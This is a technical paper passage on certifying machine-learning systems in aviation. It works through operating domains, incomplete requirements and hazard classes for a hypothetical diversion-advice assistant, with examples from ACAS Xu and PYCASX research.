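The paper describes work in progress and contains no measurements, so it cannot show that the wider boundary leads to a better assistant. The case for it is still fairly strong after MCAS, where Boeing assumed how pilots would react and did not design for their reactions. The difficulty comes at approval, because an applicant can guarantee what a display will do but not what an airline pilot will do in eight years. The applicant therefore has to turn the pilot's half of a team requirement into things it can support with evidence: display requirements, a training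 syllabus, and an assumption about how long checking takes, which trials with pilots can test.

### Functions and operating conditions

The adviser's function is divided into five subfunctions: collect data, exclude unusable airports, calculate time and fuel, rank airports, and display results. Werner and colleagues recommend this verb-noun form because it leaves open how each function is built. The engineers then assign every function to a part of the system and mark which parts contain a trained model. Conventional software can compare a runway length with a landing distance. Only the ranking uses a trained model, because it is hard to write rules for how captains weigh a better hospital against ten more minutes in the air. The special assurance methods for machine learning therefore apply only to the ranking function.

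The operational domain gives the conditions for all five together.

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 39,000 feet |
| Region | Europe and the surrounding seas |
| Engines running | One or two |
| Fuel remaining | 3,000 to 18,000 kg |
| Distance to the nearest usable airport | 0 to 400 nautical miles |
| Age of the weather reports | 0 to 60 minutes |
| Reason for diverting | Medical, technical, destination unavailable |
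| Excluded | Uncontrolled fire, loss of both engines |

In the table format that Werner and colleagues adapted from a standard for automated cars, engineers assume that any attribute not listed has no effect on the system, and they have to check that assumption. The adviser's table has no row for the time of day, which is harmless if the database contains airport opening hours. If it doesn't, the adviser may send a sick passenger to an airport that closed at 11 p.m.

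The ranges can also mislead when conditions combine. Suppose the aircraft has one engine running and 3,100 kg of fuel, and the nearest usable airport is 380 nautical miles away. Every value lies within its range. But this aircraft burns 6 kg per nautical mile on two engines and 7.5 on one, and it should land with a reserve of 1,200 kg, enough for 30 minutes. On one engine it needs

1,200 + 7.5 × 380 = 4,050 kg

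The aircraft would burn 2,850 kg on the way and land with 250 kg, enough for about six minutes. No airport can be reached with the required reserve, so there are no options to rank and the crew need the nearest runway. A model trained to weigh hospitals against runways for aircraft with fuel to spare is unsuitable here. The engineers therefore have to add a condition that links the table's rows: fuel must be at least 1,200 + 6 × distance with both engines running, and 1,200 + 7.5 × distance with one. On one engine, this rules out only 1.6% of the combinations of fuel and distance that the table allows, so a reviewer who tried values at random would rarely find the problem.

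The table also allows combinations that almost never occur. An airliner that loses an engine at 39,000 feet cannot stay at that altitude, but the altitude and engine rows together include hours of level flight there with an engine out. A team that took the table literally would spend money on data for that condition.

In its notes on the operational domain, EASA calls for such "correlated ranges" where appropriate. The DLR tables cannot express them. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format represents only the union of all the ranges and cannot express conditions that unfold over time. They leave both gaps to future extensions.

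Once a condition fails, the adviser must remove its ranking from the screen and show which condition failed. A ten-minute-old list would be a misleading output because the pilots could not tell it from a current one. The conventional software can still show the nearest airports by distance, with their runway lengths but no recommendation. If the fuel fluctuates around the limit, the ranking might flicker on and off, so the designers could require the conditions to hold for 30 seconds before it returns. Safety analysts should review this derived requirement, because 30 seconds without a ranking may matter to a crew in a hurry.

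### From the aircraft's conditions to the model's

The DLR framework is most useful for the last step, which is the least familiar to aviation engineers. Werner and colleagues tried the framework on PYCASX, a research program that advises pilots on how to avoid a mid-air collision. PYCASX is modelled on ACAS X, which looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified avionics. PYCASX compresses the tables into neural networks, one for advice to climb or descend (VCAS) and one for advice to turn (HCAS). Compression loses information, so a companion design, the Safety Net, adds small lookup tables to restore the correct advice.

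In the concept of operations, PYCASX is a last resort for avoiding collisions between aircraft in European Class C airspace. Both aircraft carry ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts a position obtained from satellite navigation. The two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, and the pilots must judge whether the advice is safe before following it. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), the master's thesis behind the framework, describes one scenario with a single intruder and a degraded one with several. The functional decomposition has three main functions: detecting other aircraft, working out whether a collision threatens and what to do, and informing the pilots. Only the choice of advice uses AI.

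A table of 37 rows defines the operational domain of PYCASX. To derive the design domain for VCAS, the researchers checked whether each condition in the table matters for vertical advice. They dropped latitude and longitude because a conflict works the same way over Spain as over Sweden. They kept flight rules because these affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters the data should contain.

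Altitude stayed in another form. At system level, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. VCAS needs only the difference between their altitudes, so the row became a relative altitude of −10,000 to +10,000 feet. The limit follows from other rows. Each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and VCAS looks at most 60 seconds ahead:

2 × 5,000 feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet

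An intruder further above or below cannot reach the same height in time. The horizontal limit fits the same reasoning. Two aircraft, each flying towards the other at 600 knots, together cover 20 nautical miles, or about 122,000 feet, in a minute. This is both the greatest distance in the HCAS table and the minimum radio range in the system's table. A reviewer can trace each number to a condition that a pilot would recognise, as EASA's objective for the design domain requires.

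The researchers then extended the system-level table. They looked for errors that the sensors introduce, drew a diagram of an encounter to find missing factors, and checked an existing dataset for attributes they had overlooked. The diagram revealed one missing factor, the pilot's reaction time. They also added two columns, giving the source of the data for each row and their distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. The distribution matters because a model's measured error rate predicts its performance only on data that follow the same distribution as the test data.

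The diversion adviser needs the same treatment. Its ranking model needs the spare fuel at each candidate airport, rather than the fuel on board now. Spare fuel is the fuel on board minus the burn on the way and the reserve. This parameter runs from 0 to 16,800 kg and traces back to three rows of the system's table: fuel, distance and engines. It also removes the awkward corner, because the linked condition on fuel and distance becomes "spare fuel of 0 or more" for at least one airport. But spare fuel does not capture flying time, which matters to a sick passenger. A flight diverting to an airport 20 minutes away can have the same spare fuel on arrival as a flight that started with more fuel and diverted to an airport an hour away. Flying time therefore has to be a separate parameter.

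The constituent's domain may be wider than the system's. Werner and colleagues note that training on a broader range can improve a model's performance and stability. The adviser's developers might train it on cases with slightly negative spare fuel so that the model behaves sensibly up to the limit. The system would still withdraw the ranking when spare fuel reaches zero.

Werner and colleagues judged that their framework fully met eight of the eleven requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. They count capturing operating conditions among the eight, which is generous because the format cannot link one range to another. The altitude example is better evidence for the method than this score, but collision avoidance is a favourable case because it has only a few inputs, all physical quantities, and standards already define most of the environment. The researchers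 call for a trial on a more data-driven case without such standards, and the diversion adviser would be one.

### Where definitions go wrong

A common error is to overlook a user. Suppose the airline automatically sends the adviser's list to its dispatcher on the ground, who starts arranging hotel rooms and a replacement aircraft at the first airport listed. The message names the airports but omits the age of the weather reports. When the captain prefers the second airport, the dispatcher argues for the first. The concept of operations does not include the dispatcher, and no requirement addresses this pressure on the captain.

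PYCASX has a milder version of the problem. Its table of conditions allows for a remote pilot as well as one on board, although a remote pilot gets the advice over a radio link and cannot look out of the window. Werner and colleagues concede that they only partly met the objective of identifying the users. They also set the pilot's reaction time to zero in both design domains, as earlier research had done, even though their concept of operations has the pilots check the advice first. A five-second check would use up a twelfth of the longest warning the system can give. A reviewer would notice this contradiction only by reading the documents side by side.

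Engineers may also specify an operating condition that nothing on the aircraft can check. PYCASX's domain excludes adverse weather, but the system has no weather sensor and takes data only from GPS and ADS-B. The domain also requires every intruder to carry ADS-B, but PYCASX cannot detect an intruder without it. The system therefore cannot warn the crew that it has left its domain when they most need to look outside.

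A draft of the diversion adviser's operating conditions might exclude airports with ice on the runway, but the aircraft cannot detect that ice from 200 miles away. The engineers can replace this exclusion with a condition the adviser can check, for example that the airport's latest runway report is less than 60 minutes old and mentions no ice. Ice may have formed since the report, so they also have to record the assumption that none has and give it to the safety analysts.

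Copying the domain from the available data can exclude situations in which crews need help. Suppose an airline supplies records of 15 years of diversions, in which the lowest fuel figure is 4,100 kg and both engines were always running. If an engineer adopts these values as limits, the dataset will cover the domain perfectly, but only because the domain was defined from the dataset. The assistant would then give no help to a crew with 3,500 kg of fuel and one engine running.

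Werner and colleagues argue that developers should not generate the domain from a dataset, because the data may not represent the operating conditions. They do allow developers to search a dataset for attributes they have missed. They find EASA's guidance unclear on whether it permits generating the domain from data.

They compare their HCAS table with a design domain from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. The MLEAP domain is for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that also gives horizontal advice. It has six parameters and, among other gaps, no row for aircraft type, so helicopters could end up in the training data. The distance to the intruder runs from 499 to 185,318 feet. Nobody would choose such limits for operational reasons, and they look like the smallest and largest entries in a lookup table.

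The MLEAP version also gives no units, and an apparent error in Werner and colleagues' paper shows why they matter. Its caption gives the speeds in feet per minute, which would limit the intruder to about 12 knots. The right unit is presumably feet per second, which would make the limit about 711 knots.

They criticise MLEAP for omitting the distributions that EASA requires, but their own tables leave the distribution column blank except where a value is constant. They explain that developers can fill it in only after collecting the data. If developers then copy the distribution from those data, the data will match it by construction, just as the 15 years of diversions matched the copied limits. For the adviser, somebody has to estimate beforehand how often crews will ask for help with one engine out, or at night, or in winter. A rough estimate can come from airline statistics and experienced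 pilots, and it will let the engineers compare the training data with something other than the data themselves.

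## Why the right behaviour is hard to specify

The engineers building the diversion adviser now know who will use it, on which flights and in which conditions. They still have to write down what a right answer is, so that a tester can compare the adviser's answers with it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a formal definition of correctness. Let X be all the inputs a model may receive, f the function that training produced, and g the true function, which gives the required output for each input. The model is correct if

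f(x) = g(x) for every x in X

The operational design domain describes X. A complete requirement would also have to describe g, which, as Pai remarks, is usually unknown. Engineers can write down more of g for some tasks than for others.

### Copying a known table

Engineers can list every input and output of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes in seven quantities: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

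Engineers used a program to calculate in advance the expected cost of each of the five possible answers for every combination of values on a grid. The program stored the costs in five tables, one for each previous answer, and each table covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 situations. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and picks the answer with the lowest cost.

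The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them. A complete requirement for the networks fits in one sentence: *round the situation to the nearest grid point and give the same answer as the tables.* A tester can check this by comparing the networks' answers with the tables' at all 449 million grid points.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, made this comparison for five of the networks. Where the table gave "clear of conflict", the networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of situations. Where the table called for a turn, they agreed in only 57% to 70%. An average would hide this. If 95% of situations needed no turn (an invented share), a network that agreed on 98% of those and 60% of the rest would score

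0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

That looks respectable for a network that is wrong in four out of ten situations where the aircraft has to turn.

With a complete reference, engineers can also repair the errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied Safety Nets, small tables of corrections that PYCASX also uses. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data on their own and 100% with the small table. The guarantee covers only the grid points of two simplified research systems, and the horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Boniol and colleagues use no network. They store the original tables as decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns, and get exactly the same advice from a much smaller file. If such a file fits into the aircraft's memory, there seems to be little reason to accept an approximation.

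A network that agrees with the table may still be wrong, because the table depends on somebody's judgement of how bad an unnecessary turn is compared with a near-collision. Requirements on single answers can also miss the system's purpose. One property researchers have checked is that the system commands a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that networks can satisfy such properties without preventing collisions, because the advice may change every second and the aircraft takes time to turn. They worked backwards from situations where the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For the prototype networks, they found flight paths that reached these situations from outside the system's range, even though they had assumed perfect sensors, instant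 compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight.

### Recognising a runway

A person can check whether a camera image shows a runway, by visiting the site if necessary, but nobody can write a rule that determines this from the pixels. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use this example to illustrate what they call specifiability in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse. Neither text nor modelling techniques can define every way a runway may look across all weather, lighting and sensor faults.

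A table of every possible input can't replace the rule either, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. That number has more than 24,000 digits.

A complete requirement for detecting a runway in an image would need three parts. The first is a definition of a runway that settles whether a closed runway marked with painted crosses counts, and whether one covered in snow does. The second is a limit on how much of the runway must be visible, and at what distance. The third is a rule for getting from the pixels to the answer. Engineers can write the first two, but often don't because they assume everyone knows what a runway is.

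*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), gives the pedestrian as an example of a familiar concept that nobody can fully specify. It also cites an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81% of their own earlier labels. If the people who label aircraft images are similarly inconsistent about balloons and hang-gliders, the labels treated as correct in the test set will depend partly on when they were assigned.

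### Several defensible answers

Advice on diversions is harder again, because two good captains can disagree about it. Suppose a passenger collapses with chest pains and the adviser finds two usable airports. (All figures for the adviser are again invented.)

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Drive to the hospital | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Hospital | General, no cardiac unit | Cardiac unit |
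| Runway length | 2,100 m, wet | 3,000 m, dry |
| Runway needed, with a 15% margin | 2,070 m | 1,725 m |
| Cloud base | 100 feet above the landing minimum | No low cloud |

One captain diverts to airport A because the patient will reach a doctor 17 minutes sooner. Another diverts to airport B because a cardiac unit there can treat a blocked artery and the runway leaves room for a poor landing. Neither has made a mistake. The outcome can't show which choice was right, because if the patient dies at B, nobody knows what would have happened at A.

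A complete requirement would therefore have to rank every pair of airports in every situation, or list the acceptable airports for each situation. To do that, its writers would need to know how many extra minutes of flying are justified to reach a cardiac unit, for which illnesses, and how much extra runway makes up for a wet surface.

Such advice is nevertheless in demand. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, includes suggesting alternate airports among the tasks of a virtual co-pilot that offers a second opinion. *LeRAAT* (2025), which describes a language-model adviser connected to a flight simulator, gives choosing an alternate after a system failure as an example of what such models could do.

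The assistant that searches the manuals is hard to specify for a different reason. Most of its answers can be judged right or wrong, but no one can list every question it might be asked. A pilot may ask about a fuel pump by its part number, its nickname or the light that has come on. A complete requirement would have to cover every question a crew might ask and state, for each one, the facts the answer must contain, the manual and revision that apply to the aircraft, and the warnings the answer must include. It would also have to accept many wordings of the same facts and define what the assistant should do when the manuals do not cover a question, which is when the crew may need help most.

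### Requirements hidden in the data

Developers usually deal with this by collecting examples. Vidot and colleagues describe developers gathering millions of images and betting that these will complete the requirements. Schweiger and colleagues, citing an earlier report, object that the data "(invisibly)" contain the requirements that people would otherwise have written, and that this is incompatible with accepted certification practice.

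The claim has some merit. A labelled example is a small requirement because it fixes the output for one input. A set of 200,000 labelled images fixes the output at 200,000 points, and training produces a function that passes through or near those points. Between them, the output depends on the network's structure and the training method, neither of which was chosen as a requirement about runways.

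A larger problem is that examples fit many rules at once. Suppose an airline has records of 500 medical diversions. In 480 of them, the captain chose an airport that had both the best hospital within reach and one of the airline's maintenance bases, because the bases are all near large cities. Two rules fit these 480 records equally well:

- Go to the airport with the best hospital.
- Go to the airport with a maintenance base.

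In the other 20 records, the hospital and the base were at different airports, and the captains split 11 to 9. A model trained on the records may learn either rule, or a mixture. More records from the same routes won't help, because the overlap will be the same.

The right reason to choose an airport in a medical diversion is its hospital, but after a generator failure it may well be the maintenance base. The records contain what captains chose but not why, and they don't show which patterns in those choices the airline wants to keep. Someone who knows what diversions are for has to decide that *in a medical diversion, the presence of a maintenance base shall not affect the ranking*, and write that down as an ordinary requirement.

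In a NASA presentation to the FAA, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) lists as an open question whether engineers can extract a usable specification from a dataset. The diversion records suggest that they can extract candidate specifications. An analyst might notice the preference for diverting to bases and bring it to the captains, who can then reject it.

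### Partial remedies

If engineers cannot write a complete requirement, they can still write several incomplete ones. Each kind fails in its own way, usually by allowing useless behaviour.

**Comparison with people.** For perception, engineers can require a model to cope with whatever people can cope with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, worked this out for recognising cars. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and measured each alteration on a scale from 0, no visible harm, to 1, where nearly all the visual information is gone. About 2,000 people saw such images for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers then found the point on the scale at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, the resulting requirement is: *if the visible change is no more than 0.84,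 the model's accuracy shall not be lower than on the original images.*

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfall could be small. With added noise, the accuracy of one widely used network fell by only 0.45 percentage points.

The requirement compares a model with its own performance on clear images, so a bad model can pass by being equally bad in frost. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, which uses a handful of brightened images, the network is right about a third of the originals and a third of the altered images, and it satisfies the requirement. A project would need a separate requirement for performance on clear images. The thresholds also apply to only one kind of image. For a set of small, blurry images, the frost limit dropped from 0.84 to 0.61, so an avionics company would have to repeat the experiment with pilots and its own camera.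 Human performance is also a low standard for a traffic detector, which is installed because pilots overlook traffic.

The idea works badly for advice. Suppose captains keep to their choice of airport when a flying time changes by one minute, and the engineers require the same of the adviser. If the adviser ranks airport A first when the flight there takes 22 minutes, it must still rank A first at 23 minutes, then at 24, and so on up to 52. A requirement that sounds reasonable therefore rules out every adviser that takes account of flying time.

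A tester who doesn't know the right ranking of airports may still know how two rankings should be related. For example, *changing the order in which the airports enter the program shall not change the ranking*, and *an airport shall not drop in the ranking because its runway becomes longer*. A computer can test these requirements on millions of invented cases without a captain to judge them. But passing both tests doesn't show that the ranking is right, because an adviser that sorts the airports alphabetically would also pass.

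Experts can judge a set of reference cases, and the adviser then has to agree with their judgements. The published work on language-model assistants mostly relies on small groups of expert pilots in some such way. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Dantas had three Brazilian fighter pilots rate three language models' answers to five questions from an air combat manual. The models averaged 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. If each pilot gave each answer one rating, an average of 4.40 could mean four perfect answers and a fifth that all three pilots rated 2. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), which describes a system that adapts its cues to the pilot's mental load during preflight checks, took its rules from expert pilots and says its figures should be treated as trends because the group was small.

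More pilots would help, but they should also write down the acceptable answers for a reference case before they read the assistant's answer. Otherwise, they may accept a fluent answer that they would never have given themselves.

Requirements that prohibit an output, such as "The adviser shall never list an airport whose runway is too short", are the easiest to justify and test. However, they cover only the errors that someone thought of, and an adviser that displays nothing would satisfy them. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) addresses the second problem by pairing prohibitions with goals. Its language models act as the pilot who monitors the systems in a simulated cockpit, and both the goals and the safety constraints come from the aircraft's handbook. Its main measure is a "safety-gated" success rate, which presumably counts a run only if the model reaches the goal without breaking a constraint.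 This approach works where a handbook prescribes the outcome, but no handbook prescribes the choice between airports A and B.

**Required abstention.** Sometimes the assistant should decline to answer. A requirement for the manual search could be: *if no passage in the manuals for this aircraft answers the question, the assistant shall reply that it has found none.* The assistant violates this requirement if it doesn't recognise that the answer is missing and answers from the manual for another variant. An assistant that always replies that it has found nothing would meet the requirement, so the engineers need a second one for how many answerable questions it must answer.

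### Rewriting "recommend the best airport"

A first draft of the adviser's main requirement might read: *the system shall recommend the best airport.* No tester could check it. Using the remedies above, the engineers can replace it with these:

| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every airport shown shall be open according to the latest notices, with weather at or above the landing minima, a runway at least 1.15 times the calculated landing distance, and spare fuel of 0 or more | Recalculate the values for each airport shown |
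| 2 | An airport that is at least as good as another on every factor, and better on one, shall rank above it | Generate such pairs by computer |
| 3 | In a medical diversion, the presence of a maintenance base shall not affect the ranking | Swap the names and base entries of two airports, leave their other data alone, and run the case again |
| 4 | In the required share of 240 reference cases, the first airport shall be one that at least four of five captains accepted beforehand | Run the cases |
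| 5 | If the model's scores for two airports differ by less than a set margin, the display shall mark the airports as equal | Compare scores and display |
| 6 | If the operating conditions hold and a usable airport exists, the list shall not be empty | Run cases across the operating conditions |
| 7 | Every reason shown shall agree with the data for that airport | Compare text and data |

Number 2 catches an adviser that ranks airports alphabetically. The test in number 3 swaps the airports' names because a model that receives a name can learn where the bases are without a separate entry for them. The required share in number 4 has to come from the hazard assessment. AVweb reports that Kairós wants crews to be able to trace the reasoning of its FOR-DEC AI, but number 7 is weaker than it looks because an adviser can truthfully say that an airport has a long runway after ranking it first for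 some other reason.

Airports A and B are both usable. A is nearer and B has the better hospital, so neither is better on every factor. All five captains accept both, although three prefer B. If the model's scores are far enough apart, the adviser can put either airport first and meet all seven requirements on the list.

The engineers still haven't specified how much extra delay a cardiac unit justifies. The patient reaches a doctor after 37 minutes at A and 54 at B, so B is better if its cardiac unit is worth more than a 17-minute delay. It may be for a heart attack, but not for a severe allergic reaction, which any hospital can treat. The crew select only "medical" on the adviser's page, so the adviser can't distinguish between the two. By trying to write the requirement, the engineers have discovered that the design lacks an input for the type of medical emergency.

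The same question applies to runway length. Airport A's runway is 30 metres longer than the required minimum, and B's is 1,275 metres longer. The first few hundred metres of that difference matter a great deal on a wet surface, but the last few hundred hardly matter. The cloud at A is above the minimum now, but the weather report can't show whether it will stay there for 22 minutes. The trained model will trade these factors off at rates nobody chose, which it learned from the diversions of captains who did not record their reasons.

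### How much the gap matters

Neogi recommends that aviation first use machine learning in flight for functions with clear requirements and outputs that can be checked and corrected. The adviser can be made to fit that description fairly well. It picks at most three airports from a fixed database, conventional software can check each one against requirement 1, and the pilots make the decision. On this view, the missing rates of exchange affect only how helpful the adviser is, because every airport on the list is safe to land at and a bad ranking loses a few minutes at worst.

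But this argument also removes the reason to use a trained model. If any order of usable airports will do, a program can sort them by distance, and the airline can avoid collecting training data and arguing with the authority. Captains can already see that a closed airport is closed. They would want help with A and B, where the requirements don't specify an answer. Similarly, if the manual search may only display the original paragraph with its revision number, its requirements become almost as clear as those of an ordinary search function, but the pilot with the failed pump has to interpret the paragraph alone. ACAS Xu also fits this pattern, since its behaviour was completely specified and an exact diagram could replace the networks.

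Airports described as "safe to land at" can also have very different safety margins. A tired crew may take the first airport without looking at the second, and 30 metres of spare wet runway is not much if the landing goes badly. For the patient, 17 minutes or a missing cardiac unit may decide the outcome.

The bounded view is still the better basis for a first approval, provided the company claims no more than it has specified. Equipment has to suit its declared intended function. If the company declares that the system "recommends the best airport", it needs evidence about A and B that it can't produce. If it declares that the system "lists usable airports in an order that experienced captains find acceptable", requirements 1 and 4 cover most of that function. Intent, one of the three Overarching Properties, concerns whether a declared function captures what people want from a system.

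### Validating an incomplete specification

The engineers know that the adviser's requirements are incomplete, so validation has to show that each requirement is right, that the engineers know where the gaps are, and that something else covers the gaps that could do harm.

The captains can first check the requirements for contradictions. If two airports are identical except that one is a minute nearer, requirement 2 ranks the nearer one higher, but requirement 5 has the display mark them as equal. A programmer given both requirements will follow one without telling anyone. The captains might resolve the conflict by having the display list the nearer airport first and note that the difference is too small to matter.

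A requirement can also be clear, testable and wrong. One plausible example is that removing the third airport from the list should not change the order of the first two. Suppose the list ranks A first and B second, and the third airport is ten minutes from A but far from B. The third airport makes A more attractive, because a crew who find A in fog can continue to the third. Without it, B may be the better choice. A captain would probably spot this within a minute of seeing an example, but might well accept the requirement if it were stated only in the abstract.

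To find gaps, the engineers can ask a colleague to design the worst adviser that still meets every requirement. An adviser that sorts airports by name fails requirement 2. One that sorts them by flying time fails it only when two airports are equally far away, so the colleague adds the other factors as tie-breakers and the adviser passes. This crude adviser might also pass requirement 4, if the nearest usable airport was acceptable in most of the reference cases. The cases are then too easy, and the team needs more in which the nearest airport is a poor choice.

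The cases also have to be spread over the operating conditions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapts the carmakers' safety standard to machine learning. Because a learned component lacks some requirements, the paper adds coverage of the input domain to the checks on requirements. For the adviser, three reasons for diverting, two engine states, four bands of fuel and three of weather make 72 combinations, so the 240 cases would average more than three per combination. But if the team takes all the cases from the airline's records, in which both engines were always running, 36 combinations have no cases, and the captains have to invent some.

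Such a grid includes only the factors that the engineers have thought of. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found a single framework that tests a dataset against an outside reference. It collects the important concepts from texts about the subject and checks whether the data contain them. The adviser's engineers could search diversion reports in the same way. If several crews report that an airport had no steps tall enough to reach the aircraft's door, and no factor in the grid covers this, the engineers have found a gap that would matter for a patient on a stretcher.

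Then they have to check that the requirements achieve their purpose. Neogi asks engineers to check that the component meets its specification, that the assumptions about its surroundings hold, and that the two together deliver the safety property the system needs. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend writing this reasoning down as a satisfaction argument, which explains why the lower requirements are enough to meet the higher one. For example, the higher requirement might be that the crew must not begin an approach to a closed airport. The argument would be that the adviser lists only airports that are open according to notices up to an hour old, and that air traffic control tells the crew about any later closure before they begin the approach. This works only if air traffic control does tell them, which the adviser's engineers can't influence. They have to ask controllers whether this happens,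 and check whether it also happens at small airfields in the middle of the night.

There is no agreed point at which a partial specification is good enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins say that defining one is challenging, and find that the York methods for assuring autonomous systems and their learned components provide no detailed criteria for judging the requirements. They expect monitoring in operation to fill some of the gaps. Until someone proposes a criterion, the applicant has to list everything left open, such as how to rank two airports when neither is better on every factor. For each item, the safety analysts then have to work out what could happen to the aircraft and its occupants if the adviser gets it wrong.

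## From hazards to measurable safety requirements

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts assign a severity class to each way the adviser could fail. The class limits how often that failure may happen, and engineers can derive a measurable error rate from that limit.

The analysts can begin without understanding how the model works. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises on complying with rule 25.1309, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground. The software may be complex, but its failures are false alerts, misleading information or the loss of any prediction. Analysts can write a similar list for a neural network.

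### Severity classes and their targets

The FAA uses five classes. The last column adds the assurance level that usually goes with each.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or much more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
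| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The applicant must calculate the probability of catastrophic failures, but not of minor ones. In addition, no single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

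The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed about a tenth of them on aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target therefore rests on a rough guess about how many things can go wrong. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under both the target and the ban on single failures have proved acceptably safe in service.

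The unit of a failure probability matters as well as its value. When a failure matters only during landing, the FAA has the applicant divide its probability per flight by one hour, even if the flight lasts four. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a table they call notional, which allows 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for a runway detector with a major failure condition. By the FAA's conversion, that figure is ten times too high.

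### Four ways the adviser can fail

The mildest failure is a loss of output. The screen shows that no ranking is available, and the crew go back to their charts and the radio. On its own this is minor. But the FAA wants analysts to consider functions together, and the datalink failure that stops the adviser may also remove the weather reports that the crew would otherwise read themselves. Losing both may be major.

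A misleading output is worse. Suppose a fault has cost the aircraft part of its braking, and the adviser ranks an airport with a short, wet runway above one with a long, dry runway five minutes further on. Nothing on the screen looks wrong. The analysts class this failure as hazardous, on the assumption that the aircraft would leave the end of the runway slowly and that few people would be hurt. They also consider a crew who arrive to find the airport closed. The 30-minute fuel reserve normally takes them to another one, but an isolated island may have no other within reach, and then the failure is catastrophic. To rule that out, the analysts add a requirement: *the adviser shall list an airport only if another usable airport lies within 20 minutes of it.*

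Omissions can also mislead the crew. If a usable airport is missing from the list, they may conclude that it is closed. Pai found that an earlier study of an emergency-braking system had misclassified this kind of failure by treating a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. But an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is running normally, and the crew then have no reason to look more carefully.

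Late output can leave the crew without advice or give them wrong advice. If the screen stays blank for two minutes, they have temporarily lost the adviser. If a ranking appears after two minutes and looks current, it may be wrong, because at 450 knots the aircraft has flown 15 nautical miles since the adviser read its position. If an airport is directly behind the aircraft, flying those 15 miles and then back again adds 30 miles to the trip and burns an extra 180 kg of fuel. The airport is no longer usable if the adviser calculated that the aircraft would reach it with less than 180 kg to spare.

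The fourth failure is a ranking that appears outside the operating conditions, for example when one engine is running and there is too little fuel to spend time comparing airports. The crew need the nearest runway, but the list is ranked partly by access to hospitals. The flight management computer separately predicts the fuel on landing for the route the crew enter, and would probably warn them if it were too low. The FAA counts a similar function in another system as an alleviating factor, as long as the same failure does not affect both. The analysts therefore class the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic.

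| Failure condition | Class | Target per flight hour | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output | Minor | 10⁻³ | Show within 5 seconds that there is no ranking |
| Misleading output | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Limit the probability of a dangerous error |
| Late output that looks current | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Discard any ranking calculated from a position more than 30 seconds old |
| Output outside the operating conditions | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Check the conditions in conventional software before every display |

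Three rows rated hazardous put the function at level B, but the draft ED-324 covers nothing above level C. EASA is similarly cautious, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying that its proposed framework begins by "limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The applicant therefore has to reduce the harm the adviser can do, or design the system so that something other than the model meets the level B requirements.

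Three of the requirements in the table are ordinary software requirements that a tester can check directly. The limit on misleading output still needs a numerical value.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

Pai shows how to get such a number for a camera system. While the aircraft taxis, its emergency-braking system uses a neural network to look for "No Entry" signs in each image. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots are looking for the signs anyway, so a failure of the alert is minor.

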